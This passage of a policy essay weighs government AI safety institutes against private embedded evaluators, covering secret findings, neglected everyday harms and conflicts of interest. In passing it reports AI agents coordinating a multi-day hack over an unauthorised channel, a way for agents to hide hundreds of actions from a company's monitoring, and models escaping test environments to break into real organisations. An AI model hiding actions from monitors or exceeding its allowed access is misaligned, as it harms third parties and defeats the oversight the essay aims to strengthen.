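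Even an honest summary may reassure readers too much, because some problems appear only after long use. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, published by the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, notes that Anthropic carried out a 24-hour review before using Mythos Preview more widely inside the company. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. The paper concludes that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control, and it recommends releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use. That seems right, and it means an institute should state what its tests were too short to detect.

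### Can anyone check a secret finding?

If AISI tells a minister that a model could help someone make a pathogen, other scientists can't examine the evidence because it is secret. They can't check whether the test was too easy, whether the questions were in the model's training data, or whether the staff misread its answers, so they can't tell a weak institute from a good one.

Outsiders can't check an institute's evaluations from published scores alone. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted by the Associated Press, points out that an agent can book the right flight and still make a serious mistake along the way. Outsiders therefore also need the transcripts, which may contain dangerous material.

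Some results, such as a recipe, should never be public, as defenders of secrecy argue. That is no reason to withhold the number of runs, the amount of computing used or the qualifications of the people who graded the answers. Reviewers with security clearance could check what stays secret. A second institute could also repeat the test, but the two would need to keep their judgements separate until both had finished, or their agreement would prove little. The halt in American publication makes these checks harder because it covers results that outsiders could have checked safely.

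### Are the institutes looking at the wrong harms?

Sexualised images generated by Grok harmed people while AISI was concentrating on weapons and cyber-attacks. Critics think this shows that an institute can succeed at its official task and still miss the harms that ordinary people notice.

AISI's work is broader than this criticism suggests. It has studied whether chatbots mislead voters, flatter their users or admit to being AI when asked, and has worked to prevent AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. But a study of how chatbots behave in general doesn't stop a particular company from releasing a harmful product.

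A small institute can reasonably leave everyday harms to regulators, but only if those regulators have technical staff. If they don't, the institute could lend them a few engineers and its software, which would cost much less than adding every kind of harm to its own mandate. Ministers should say publicly which body is responsible for each risk, so that nobody assumes a test by AISI covered all of them.

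### Could private evaluators do the job?

AI companies have started to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. In the same Associated Press report, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role is left for government testing if companies hire their own evaluators.

These embedded evaluators can see things that AISI can't. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic promised its evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they could watch training and question staff. In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026, two non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, each sent one researcher, who could examine internal code and documents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents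 to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. A tester who could only send questions to a finished model would have had little chance of finding this flaw.

The company still controls the work. In the pilot, OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the public summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal what it had removed. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed the faults in its working safeguards, but they had not verified this.

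METR had similar difficulty when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate a hack lasting several days. But OpenAI set the terms, limited the investigation to one week of a two-month episode and let the researchers into its offices for only a few days, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*.

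Evaluators that are businesses can also have a financial conflict of interest. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, although the two companies already had a commercial partnership. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they examine. Non-profits that fund their own work avoid this conflict, but a company can still decline to invite them back.

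Government testers don't depend on fees from developers, and they can compare several companies' models using the same tests. They can also use classified knowledge, for instance to judge whether a hostile state already has better malicious software than a model can write. A private firm can employ people with security clearance, but the government still decides what classified information they see. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis and cybersecurity among the skills that governments bring.

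This advantage exists only if the institute uses it. If most of its researchers lack clearance and they run public benchmarks on released models, the institute does little that METR couldn't do. It also can't claim to be especially competent at containment. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (2026) reports that Claude models reached the internet and broke into three real organisations during tests in environments supplied by Irregular, a private firm. Configuration errors had connected those environments to the internet, whereas AISI had provided internet access deliberately.

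Government and private evaluators should divide the work. Private evaluators embedded in a company are better placed to examine its training, internal use and monitoring. A government institute should concentrate on dangers that require secret knowledge, on comparisons between companies, and on checking the private evaluators' methods. It especially needs experienced researchers to check those methods, because an official who has never tested a model will struggle to judge whether an expensive evaluation was thorough.
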